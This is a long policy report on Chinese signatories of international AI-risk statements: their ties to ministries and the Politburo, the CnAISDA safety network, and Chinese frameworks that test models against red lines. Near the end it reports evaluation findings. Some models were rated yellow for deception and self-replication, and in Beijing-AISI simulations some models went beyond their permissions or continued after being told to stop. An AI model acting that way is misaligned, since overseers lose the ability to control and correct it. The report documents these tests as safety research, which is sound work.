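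The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Yao as a signatory, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Ya-Qin Zhang as another. The institute's newsletter lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who signed. This is probably Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, although the newsletter doesn't name his company.

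If so, he may not have thought he was giving up much. Three weeks before the statement came out, he said that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports that he also thought the idea too vague to predict a date for. The following year Zhipu raised money for a model that would help train its own successors. Its managers evidently saw no conflict with the statement, or didn't think it bound them.

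In September 2026 AI Safety Connect, an organisation that had signed the Global Call, joined several partners in issuing a statement on limiting recursive self-improvement. Such limits could directly affect Zhipu's plan. It is unclear whether any Chinese scientists signed the statement.

### Who drops out as the demands get harder

The table orders the statements roughly by how strong their demands are, with the mildest on the left. For the London and superintelligence statements, it includes only people the organisers, Tsinghua or the press have named, so there may be other Chinese signatories.

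| Signatory | Extinction 2023 | London 2026 | Venice 2024 | Science 2024 | Oxford 2023 | Shanghai 2025 | Global Call 2025 | Pause 2023 | Superintelligence 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (Tsinghua) | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Xue Lan (Tsinghua) | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
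| Fu Ying (former vice minister) | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | |
| Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | |
| Gao Qiqi (Fudan) | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| He Tianxing (Tsinghua); Lu Chaochao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | |
| Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | | | ✓ | | | | | | |
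| Xu Wei (Tsinghua); Pan Xudong (Fudan); Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | | | | | | ✓ | | | |
| Wei Kai; Hu Naying (CAICT) | | | | | | ✓ | | | |
| Huang Tiejun (BAAI); Liang Zheng; Zhan Xianyuan (Tsinghua) | | | | | | | ✓ | | |
| Tang Jie (Zhipu) | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| Zhu Yibo (StepFun); Tian Tian (RealAI) | | | | | | ✓ | | | |
| Zhang Peng (Zhipu) | | | | | | | | | probably |

*IDAIS's list for Venice omits Ya-Qin Zhang, but he helped convene the meeting and the organisers count him as a signatory elsewhere.

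The number of Chinese signatories drops most clearly between statements calling for red lines and those calling for outright prohibition. Fifteen people from Chinese institutions signed in Shanghai and at least nine signed the Global Call, but only two are known to have signed the superintelligence statement, and a third probably did. Xue Lan is the best example of someone who supports strict rules but has not visibly supported a halt. He signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, co-wrote the Science article and signed the Global Call, but the publicity for the pause letter and the superintelligence statement doesn't mention him. Fu Ying has a similar but shorter record.

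A gap in the table doesn't mean someone refused to sign. The IDAIS lists depend partly on who attended. Zeng isn't on the Shanghai list, for example, but he signed the Global Call two months later.

Fewer company staff signed the later statements, and they came from fewer companies. Four signed in Beijing, two signed in Shanghai, and Tang signed the Global Call together with his company. Li Hang of ByteDance signed in Beijing but is not on the later lists, and no one from Alibaba or Tencent is on any IDAIS list from 2023 to 2025. By the time the statements call for a prohibition, Zhipu is the only Chinese developer that may still be represented.

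No serving Chinese official signed even the mildest statements. The organisers didn't exclude officials, since Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed in Venice. The closest Chinese equivalents were the two CAICT employees who signed in Shanghai, who advise a ministry but don't speak for it.

### What a signature shows

None of these statements is legally binding, and signing the Global Call only requires filling in an online form, which its organisers review. The signatories include Yao, a teacher in Guizhou and several school students.

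Signing does not seem to have hurt anyone's career. In June 2026, eight months after the superintelligence statement, Tsinghua University publicised Yao's signature on the London text in an article that still described him as the dean of two of its schools. A leading Chinese university would be unlikely to advertise something it thought the Party disliked. The government may even welcome such signatures, since they make China look responsible without burdening its industry.

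There are limits to how closely anyone can have managed this, though. The Global Call's list of signatories describes Audrey Tang as "Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador and First Digital Minister". Chinese institutions usually avoid anything that might treat Taiwan as a country, yet two Beijing institutes signed the appeal. Perhaps they hadn't seen who else was signing.

Supporting a prohibition is better evidence of what a scientist thinks, because official policy doesn't call for one. MIRI collected encouraging statements by the Chinese government, and many discuss risk, including Xi's July 2026 call for measures "to forestall loss of control". But none of the official statements in the collection proposes to forbid superintelligence, and MIRI, which wants such a ban, would surely have included one that did. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were therefore asking for more than their government had when they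 signed the October 2025 statement, so they can't simply have been repeating its position.

It is less clear that they would make the same demand to a domestic audience. In February 2026 a commentator from the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng about the superintelligence letter. Zeng warned that a superintelligence might turn out to be "super-malevolent", doubted that today's training methods could control one, and said it would be better to "slow down a bit". In the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he also praises China's official initiative on AI governance and calls for an international institution to coordinate safety, but does not ask China to prohibit anything.

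## How the signatories advise Party leaders and ministries

Chinese officials were consulting some of the signatories years before the first international statement on AI risk. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University first lectured the Politburo in 2003, and by 2019 he chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Fu Ying had been a vice minister of foreign affairs. Both had this access before they signed, so it doesn't show that officials liked the red lines, though Xue has kept his committee post since signing. Andrew Yao, the most famous scientist among the signatories, has a less visible role in policy.

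### The best-connected signatories

| Signatory | Main posts | Best-documented link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Chairs the MOST committee; counsellor to the State Council; three Politburo lectures |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of the MOST committee |
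| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI); professor, Peking University | Founding member of the MOST committee |
| Fu Ying | Head of the Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of the College of AI and of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua | Letter from Xi Jinping in 2024 |
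| Ya-Qin Zhang | Head of the Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua | Contact with officials through the IDAIS dialogues |

**Xue Lan** is a public policy scholar, not a computer scientist. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, and his research covers crisis management as well as technology. Fudan University's July 2026 profile, *Xue Lan* (2026), confirms his two deanships and his post on the MOST committee. The source for his State Council post is his undated Tsinghua profile.

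At the end of July 2026 Xue gave the People's Daily an interview, translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy. He divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. Asked whether a pause in development could work, he didn't answer directly but warned of AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, which he called "a stage that must be avoided". This is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement. Xi had called for measures against loss of control two weeks earlier, so the general subject was safe for Xue to raise, but his point about self-improvement was more specific than Xi's warning.

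**Zeng Yi** researches brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. AI Red Lines lists him as dean of the Beijing institute, which works for the city rather than the national government. He has said that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants. MIRI records him saying, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, that nobody has "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophe.

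**Huang Tiejun** has thought about superhuman machines for longer than most of the others. In a 2015 article, he wrote hopefully about a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes this line and lists him among the signatories of the 2023 pause letter. By mid-2025 he preferred faster work on defences to slower work on capabilities, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. His institute, BAAI, has not produced much safety research, so his concern doesn't seem to have determined how it spends its money. Neither BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, nor its director, Wang Zhongyuan, was a founding member of the MOST committee.

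**Fu Ying** is a diplomat by training. Her centre at Tsinghua, CISS, says it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. These are Track 2 dialogues, held between well-connected people who don't formally represent their governments. In February 2025 she wrote a newspaper article urging the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open-source models. Fu accepted that criminals may find these models easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find problems, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. This view suits China's many developers of open models.

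**Andrew Yao** spent about thirty years at American universities before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. He founded the Yao Class there, a very selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have started several leading AI companies. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said of AI, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He was more measured at the same conference a year later. According to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms, and that experts think people may struggle to control it once it is smarter than they are.

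**Ya-Qin Zhang** started the dialogues in 2023 with Yao, Bengio and Stuart Russell. He and Yao were also senior advisers on the first international scientific report on AI safety, which the British government commissioned. His best-known warning is probably the 2023 extinction statement, which he signed. Neither he nor Yao was a founding member of the MOST committee.

### How expert committees work

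A ministry that wants outside advice on AI can set up a committee, choose its members and give it a task. The members study the problem, collect comments and write a text, which the ministry can publish, use in its own rules or ignore.

MOST set up its AI governance committee in March 2019. Xue said its job was to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists seven members:

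- Xue Lan, the chair
- Zeng Yi
- Huang Tiejun
- Gao Qiqi, a political scientist now at Fudan
- Li Renhan of Shanghai University
- Zhou Bowen, then at the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi of Megvii, a face-recognition company

Xue, Zeng, Huang and Gao all later signed at least one IDAIS statement.

This is a high proportion, but it doesn't show that warning about AI gets people onto committees. The ministry chose these members more than four years before the first IDAIS meeting. Officials may have wanted people who already took the risks seriously, as Huang did, or the committee work may have made some members more concerned.

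People outside the committee could contribute too. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and AI scientist who later met the IDAIS participants in Beijing, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. In May 2019 the minister, Wang Zhigang, announced that the committee was drafting principles for AI, and the committee published eight on 17 June. The drafters wanted researchers to keep anticipating "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", but set no limits on what anyone could build.

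Other committees give the signatories less of a role. In November 2017 the government launched a Strategic Advisory Committee for its national AI plan. Its members included Xue and five people from industry. One member told a Chinese newspaper that the committee would offer professional, strategic guidance, particularly on the AI industry. But according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Chinese press had reported only two events that the whole committee attended, its first meeting and a conference in February 2019. Xue's membership is therefore only weak evidence of access.

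In December 2024 the industry ministry, the MIIT, announced a 41-member committee on AI standards. Its work includes model evaluation, large language models and risk management, so it could in principle turn a vague red line into a pass-or-fail test. The committee has academic members, but TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) lists prominent members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. If the red lines ever become technical standards, companies that never endorsed them will play a large part in writing the tests.

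### The ethical norms of 2021

The MOST committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. The drafting of these norms is the best-documented case of future signatories helping to write an official Chinese text on human control of AI. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates the norms and the ministry's introduction to them. The drafters investigated, wrote a text and asked for opinions. The norms set out six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones, which apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI.

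One of the basic requirements is controllability. People must have the right to refuse an AI service, and to stop interacting with it or end an AI system's operation at any time. The passage ends with the instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control."

The committee's 2021 norms were worded more strongly than its 2019 principles. In the principles, the committee repeated Xi's phrase about *anquan*, reliable and controllable AI, and added that AI systems should "continuously improve" their controllability, which a developer could satisfy with modest progress. In the norms, it instead asked for human control at all times. It also tied control to a right to switch systems off, which is close to what AI safety researchers mean by "control". Sheehan considers the norms the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered Chinese policy discussions.

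But the passage can also be read in a more ordinary way, in which the rights to refuse a service and to leave a conversation protect a bank customer who would rather talk to a person than a chatbot. In its introduction, the ministry lists privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the concerns the drafters considered, and does not mention systems that escape their operators. The committee also told people not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks", which a company could quote against anyone who warned of extinction.

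It is also unclear who proposed the sentence on human control, because the committee hasn't published its drafts. Xue may deserve some of the credit as chair. Huang was a founding member, and that same year he and Gao Wen co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI. Zeng or a ministry official could also have suggested the sentence. Several future signatories belonged to the committee that issued the norms, but any claim that one of them persuaded a reluctant ministry is inference.

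The norms had no legal force, and the committee didn't explain how anyone would enforce them or set penalties for breaking them. A sentence very similar to one in the norms later appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023. Sheehan treats it as an echo of the norms that gave the principle the top leadership's approval. If he is right, China's leader adopted a committee of experts' wording two years after they wrote it. But the phrase is common, so Xi's drafters could have found it elsewhere.

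The link to binding rules is even weaker. On 3 April 2026 the MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics reviews of AI research and technology, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) reports. The measures extend a system in which institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own work. An earlier draft, which appears in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), cites as its basis a law on scientific progress, a policy document on research ethics and a set of general rules for ethics reviews, but not the 2021 norms. Chinese officials tend to cite laws and formal policy documents in such lists, so the omission doesn't prove that they ignored the norms. Still, the Chinese AI ethics rules with the most practical effect seem to be based on other documents, and the MIIT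 led the work on them rather than the ministry that Xue's committee advises.

### Advice to the State Council

The premier appoints the State Council's counsellors, who study problems, comment on policy and send recommendations to the government. Officials don't have to follow their advice. The post gives Xue a regular way to reach the State Council without going through MOST. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the council. None of this shows what he has recommended on AI.

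The State Council's own research centre also invites Xue to speak. In March 2026 he sat on a panel about AI governance at the centre's China Development Forum, a large annual conference in Beijing. Another panellist, former MOST vice minister Li Meng, wanted China to firmly prevent AI from acquiring the ability to escape human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the panel (2026), though he spent most of his speech on growth, jobs, energy use and sharing AI's benefits. Xue's committee advises MOST, so Li could have picked up this concern from Xue, but Xue could also have picked it up from Li, or both men from elsewhere.

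### Internal reports and consultative bodies

Much advice to Chinese leaders never becomes public. Typically, a professor writes a short report, sometimes because a ministry has asked for one, and the university or academy sends it upward. The leader's staff decide whether it is worth reading. A senior official who receives it may respond with a *pishi*, though most reports probably get none.

Singer and colleagues note that Xue's institute has made recommendations on China's domestic AI governance. Outsiders usually can't tell which officials read such recommendations or what they did with them. Confidential reports may be the signatories' most important way to influence policy, since an expert can be franker in them than in a newspaper, but the reports may also achieve very little.

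China's national consultative bodies work more openly. The main one, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, meets every March and includes many scientists and company heads. Members submit proposals, and the responsible ministry has to reply, though it can decline them. According to his Tsinghua profile, Xue sits on the standing committee of a related body, the China Association for Science and Technology, which represents scientists to the Party and the government. This gives him standing among officials but no power to make decisions about AI.

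The legislature also invites experts. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the standing committee of the National People's Congress on AI and its effects on society. The committee would have to approve any national AI law. According to *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan began by stressing how much importance Xi attached to the technology. Tan isn't among the known Chinese signatories of the international statements.

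### The Party's role in universities

Singer and colleagues explain that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals. A Party committee also oversees each university. These ties to the Party help a well-placed professor, because the people who run Tsinghua can take an idea to the leadership. They also give the professor's superiors a reason to discourage ideas the leadership would dislike.

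Public statements by Chinese scientists therefore need careful interpretation. According to Logogram, sensible academics avoid contradicting Party policy, and some prominent people repeat messages they have been told to promote. But where the leaders haven't settled on a view, experts have a good deal of freedom, and their statements give some indication of what they think. Many of the warnings also come from speeches given in Chinese to audiences in China and not publicized abroad, so they were probably not staged for foreigners.

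Tsinghua seems comfortable with such warnings. In April 2026 Xue joined American scholars at a Capitol Hill meeting that Senator Sanders convened to discuss existential risks from AI. His institute publicised the meeting in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) as a joint warning by leading scholars of both countries. A Chinese university would be very unlikely to do this if it expected trouble from the Party. But the Party can easily tolerate a warning that also presents China as willing to cooperate.

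### Who lectures the Politburo

The most prestigious invitation is to a two-hour Politburo study session, where an expert usually lectures the Party's leaders for much of the time. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the sessions in 2002. The topics reflect the general secretary's priorities. An anonymous author explains in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that Party staff choose the lecturer and then work on the text with them, sometimes for months. The lecturer may rehearse as many as three times.

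Xi gives a speech at the session, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. The lecture stays private. Ministries may quote Xi's remarks later, as the MIIT did in its 2021 guidance on blockchain, which drew on a 2019 session. ChinaTalk argues that the sessions usually spread the leader's existing views rather than develop new ones. If so, a lecturer has little chance to change anyone's mind during the session, but may have some influence during the months of preparation.

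The Politburo has held two sessions on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first, on 31 October 2018. He explained the subject and gave his "opinions and suggestions", according to the official report in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second, on 25 April 2025, and also made proposals, according to his university's reprint of the official report. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes that there was no AI session in between.

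Neither man is a known Chinese signatory of any of the international statements, though the lists for the London and superintelligence statements are incomplete. This is probably the best evidence that the signatories' access has limits, since the Party could have asked Yao or Xue to explain AI to its leaders in 2025 but did not.

Both lecturers have nonetheless expressed concern about AI. Gao worked closely on AI risk with Huang, a signatory of the Beijing statement and a co-author of his 2021 paper on AGI. Gao lectured the Politburo three years before the paper came out, so it can't be why the Party chose him, and nobody outside the room knows whether he raised such dangers in the lecture. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, where Yao spoke of people being eliminated, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

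Zheng specializes in computer vision and robotics and is a former president of his university. In 1986 he helped found an institute there. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls it China's first institute dedicated to AI research. He has called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that technology has sometimes caused "disasters for humanity". These warnings are milder and more general than Yao's.

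Analysts disagree about what Zheng's selection means. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Helen Toner of CSET describes him as an "old-school machine learning researcher" who works outside the areas now booming. She thinks the choice suggests the Politburo had no special interest in recent developments such as large language models or future ones such as superintelligence. ChinaTalk points out that both Politburo lecturers on AI have spoken about its risks, and compares the experts Xi favours to Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton rather than to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of such fears. That comparison fits Yao much better than Zheng. Zheng's background matches the government's priorities in robotics and industry, which explains the choice at least as well as his remarks on risk do.

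Xue spoke to the Politburo about science policy in 2003, emerging industries in 2011 and emergency management on 29 November 2019, according to the Tsinghua SDG Institute. Few academics can have been invited so often, and the last invitation came from Xi's Politburo. When Xi called in 2025 for early warnings and emergency responses to AI risks, a ChinaTalk writer saw signs that Xue's and Yao's thinking had reached the top of the Party. That may be right, since Xue is an expert on both emergencies and AI. But Chinese officials use much the same language when planning for floods and epidemics, and they could have applied it to AI without an academic's advice.

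### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

In a letter dated 11 June 2024, Xi replied to Yao, who had written to him about twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and expressed his determination to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation", according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). Xinhua's account of Yao's letter does not mention AI risk, but people often cite Xi's reply as evidence that he listens to scientists who worry about AI.

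Xi's reply does not either. The full Chinese text, which Northwest A&F University reprinted, is a few sentences long. Xi thanks Yao for his patriotism and his work, and asks him to keep looking for ways to train innovative people within China, to encourage research across disciplines, and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology. The reply does not contain the term for artificial intelligence or the word *anquan* in either of its meanings.

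Xi was therefore praising Yao as a teacher who had come home from America and trained a generation of Chinese computer scientists. Nothing in the letter suggests that Xi had read the Beijing statement, which Yao had signed three months earlier, or that he agreed with it. But the letter does show that Yao was still in favour, and a professor with a personal letter from the president can probably speak more freely than most. Three weeks after the letter, Yao gave his speech in Shanghai about people being eliminated.

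## Safety institutes, model tests and company pledges

The signatories had their own organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), by February 2025, eight months after Xi's letter to Yao. Fu Ying presented it in Paris that month as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Those institutes are government bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice break into a computer network. CnAISDA was not set up to run such tests, but some of its member institutions, Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing and the private organisation Concordia AI all run them. Companies have also promised to test their own models. Of these testers, only the companies can stop a model's release.

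### How CnAISDA came about

Singer and colleagues reconstructed CnAISDA's origins from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The documents help check the interviews, since people who help build an organisation have reason to exaggerate its official backing. In this account, some Chinese experts began to want an institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The first public sign came in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised the subject.

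Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that same month. In July the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as a sign that the leadership would back an institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutions that seemed to be bids to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. The people involved seem to have disagreed about who should lead the institute, who should belong to it and what form it should take.

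In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA used when it launched five months later, so its founders had probably already decided by September to form a network. With a network, the government didn't have to choose one institution over the others. Zeng also came to lead Beijing's own institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).

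CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its other members include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the research institute under the MIIT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, also under the MIIT, which mostly supports industry associations and had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to speak for economic development in a group largely concerned with safety.

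Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao leads, hosted the launch. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by the same researchers in AI Frontiers after the summer of 2025, names seven of CnAISDA's leaders. Six have signed at least one of the international statements: Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. The seventh is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

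### Red lines in the founding text

At the launch, CnAISDA handed out a document with six proposals. One was that scientists and governments agree on red lines. They would also set thresholds that trigger a warning when an AI system could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. The document doesn't list any red lines. The Chinese version also calls for agreement on red lines, but it calls for early warning of such systems without mentioning thresholds. This makes it weaker, because testers can check a system against a fixed threshold.

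Another passage by CnAISDA's founders closely resembles the Beijing statement, whose signatories wanted governments to register models, partly to stop dangerous ones from spreading or operating. The founders wanted the world to stay informed about the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The wording is so specific that the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the founders left out registration and gave the task to the "international community" instead of to each government, so they asked nothing in particular of the Chinese government. They also made the United Nations the central forum, as the Chinese government prefers.

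The resemblance shows that the signatories could put their ideas into the founding text of their own organisation. It is harder to say whether they changed what the government wanted. Ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by February 2025, so Beijing would probably have wanted one even without the signatories. They may have had more influence on the institute's focus. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's first public document, by contrast, mentioned existential risk, although it was written for an audience in Paris.

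### What CnAISDA does

Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one, which may reflect what each audience wants to hear.

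Fu said the government had supported the founding of CnAISDA but did not say which part of it. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed the backing in public, according to AI Frontiers. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions. CnAISDA's lack of domestic powers fits this diplomatic explanation well.

Even the diplomacy has been difficult. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars Americans from trading with listed organisations or transferring technology to them. Scientists can still talk to BAAI, but it is unclear how much they can discuss on a technical subject such as AI, and American institutions may prefer to stay away. Other countries have been more open. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system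 misbehave.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA held well-attended panels on topics such as how countries could verify an agreement on AI. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement there to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Because its members are governments, it could take over some of the international work that China had left to a network of professors.

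Testing has developed outside CnAISDA. In November 2026 a group co-led by Zeng, one of CnAISDA's leaders, surveyed what governments were doing about frontier AI. In the passage on national practice, the group mentions the American institute's work on standards and the British institute's tests of more than 30 systems, but for China it mentions only rules. Zeng would probably have included CnAISDA's tests if it had run any.

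### How a red line becomes a test

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have made the most detailed Chinese attempt to make red lines measurable. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version on 19 July 2026. Wang and Gao (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, reported for Chinese state television that a forum in Shanghai released five products the same day, including technical tools, grading standards and emergency plans. The new version was probably one of the five.

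The framework has two thresholds for each risk. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk that nobody should accept. This is an improvement on the Beijing statement, under which a model is either acceptable or forbidden.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, use biological weapons as their example. The process runs roughly as follows:

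1. **Threat scenario.** Someone without the necessary training wants to make and spread a dangerous pathogen, and asks a model for the knowledge they lack. The testers consider who might cause the harm, what the model would have to be able to do, and where people would be using it.
2. **Red line.** The framework rules out models that lower the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents.
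3. **Measurement.** The testers give the model standard sets of questions. One, WMDP-Bio, covers knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Another, LAB-Bench, covers practical research skills, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.
4. **Response.** Below the yellow line, in the "green zone", the developer can release the model and monitor it as usual. Between the two lines it should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line it should suspend development, release or both.

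The third step is the weakest. A model that answers exam questions well does not necessarily help a novice in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill. A trial comparing novices with and without the model would give better evidence, but it is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. The question sets are therefore more useful for deciding which models need closer study than for deciding whether a model has crossed a red line.

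*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to recent Chinese and foreign models. It examined seven kinds of risk and found that no model had crossed a red line. The table shows the results beside the closest of the five Beijing red lines.

| Risk tested | Closest Beijing red line | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
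| Biological and chemical risks | Assisting weapon development | Testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Autonomous improvement | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Autonomous replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Deception | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
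| Persuasion and manipulation | None | Mostly yellow |
| Collusion between AI systems | None | No model crossed the red line |

The laboratory tests models for four of the five Beijing red lines. It has no separate category for power seeking, perhaps because nobody has agreed on when an increase in power is undue.

The biological result also shows why the burden of proof matters. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate that a model was safe, so a model whose danger nobody could rule out would have to wait. Under the Shanghai framework, a possible yellow result led only to a call for more detailed study. If those models were in the yellow zone, their developers should have controlled who used them, which isn't possible with open-weight models.

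*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the analysis. It covered cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication but, unlike the earlier analysis, not biology.

Results like these go out of date quickly, and within about a year the 2025 result for cyber offence no longer described the best models. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-step attacks on undefended practice networks on its own. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 could not yet complete an attack on a well-defended target without help. Zeng's group cites both findings in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

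Two of the signatories are connected to this work. Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is a co-author of both sets of results, and Brian Tse, who signed in Shanghai, heads Concordia AI. But many of the methods came from abroad, and the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. This supports the view that Chinese scientists brought foreign ideas about safety into the country in a form that other Chinese testers can use.

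### Tests by other Chinese institutions

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Beijing-AISI's own set of tests. Zeng is one of the authors. Most of the others also belong to a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he is a professor, so the institute seems to depend heavily on his existing research group.

Some of its tests come close to the signatories' idea of loss of control. The testers put models into simulated operating systems and databases and gave them long tasks. Some models went beyond their permissions or carried on after a person told them to stop. A model that ignores an order to stop in a simulation isn't out of control, since the testers can still switch off the machine, but people would want to know about this behaviour before giving the model access to a real database.

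CAICT is closer to the ministries. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two high-risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. The evaluation comes close to testing the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, though that line covers only attacks that an AI system carries out by itself. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement, both work at CAICT, but it is unclear whether either took part in the evaluation. CAICT can't withdraw a model itself, but it can advise the MIIT to act on a high-risk rating.

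### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined foreign developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to produce a safety framework with risk thresholds and to take protective measures when a model reached them. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025.

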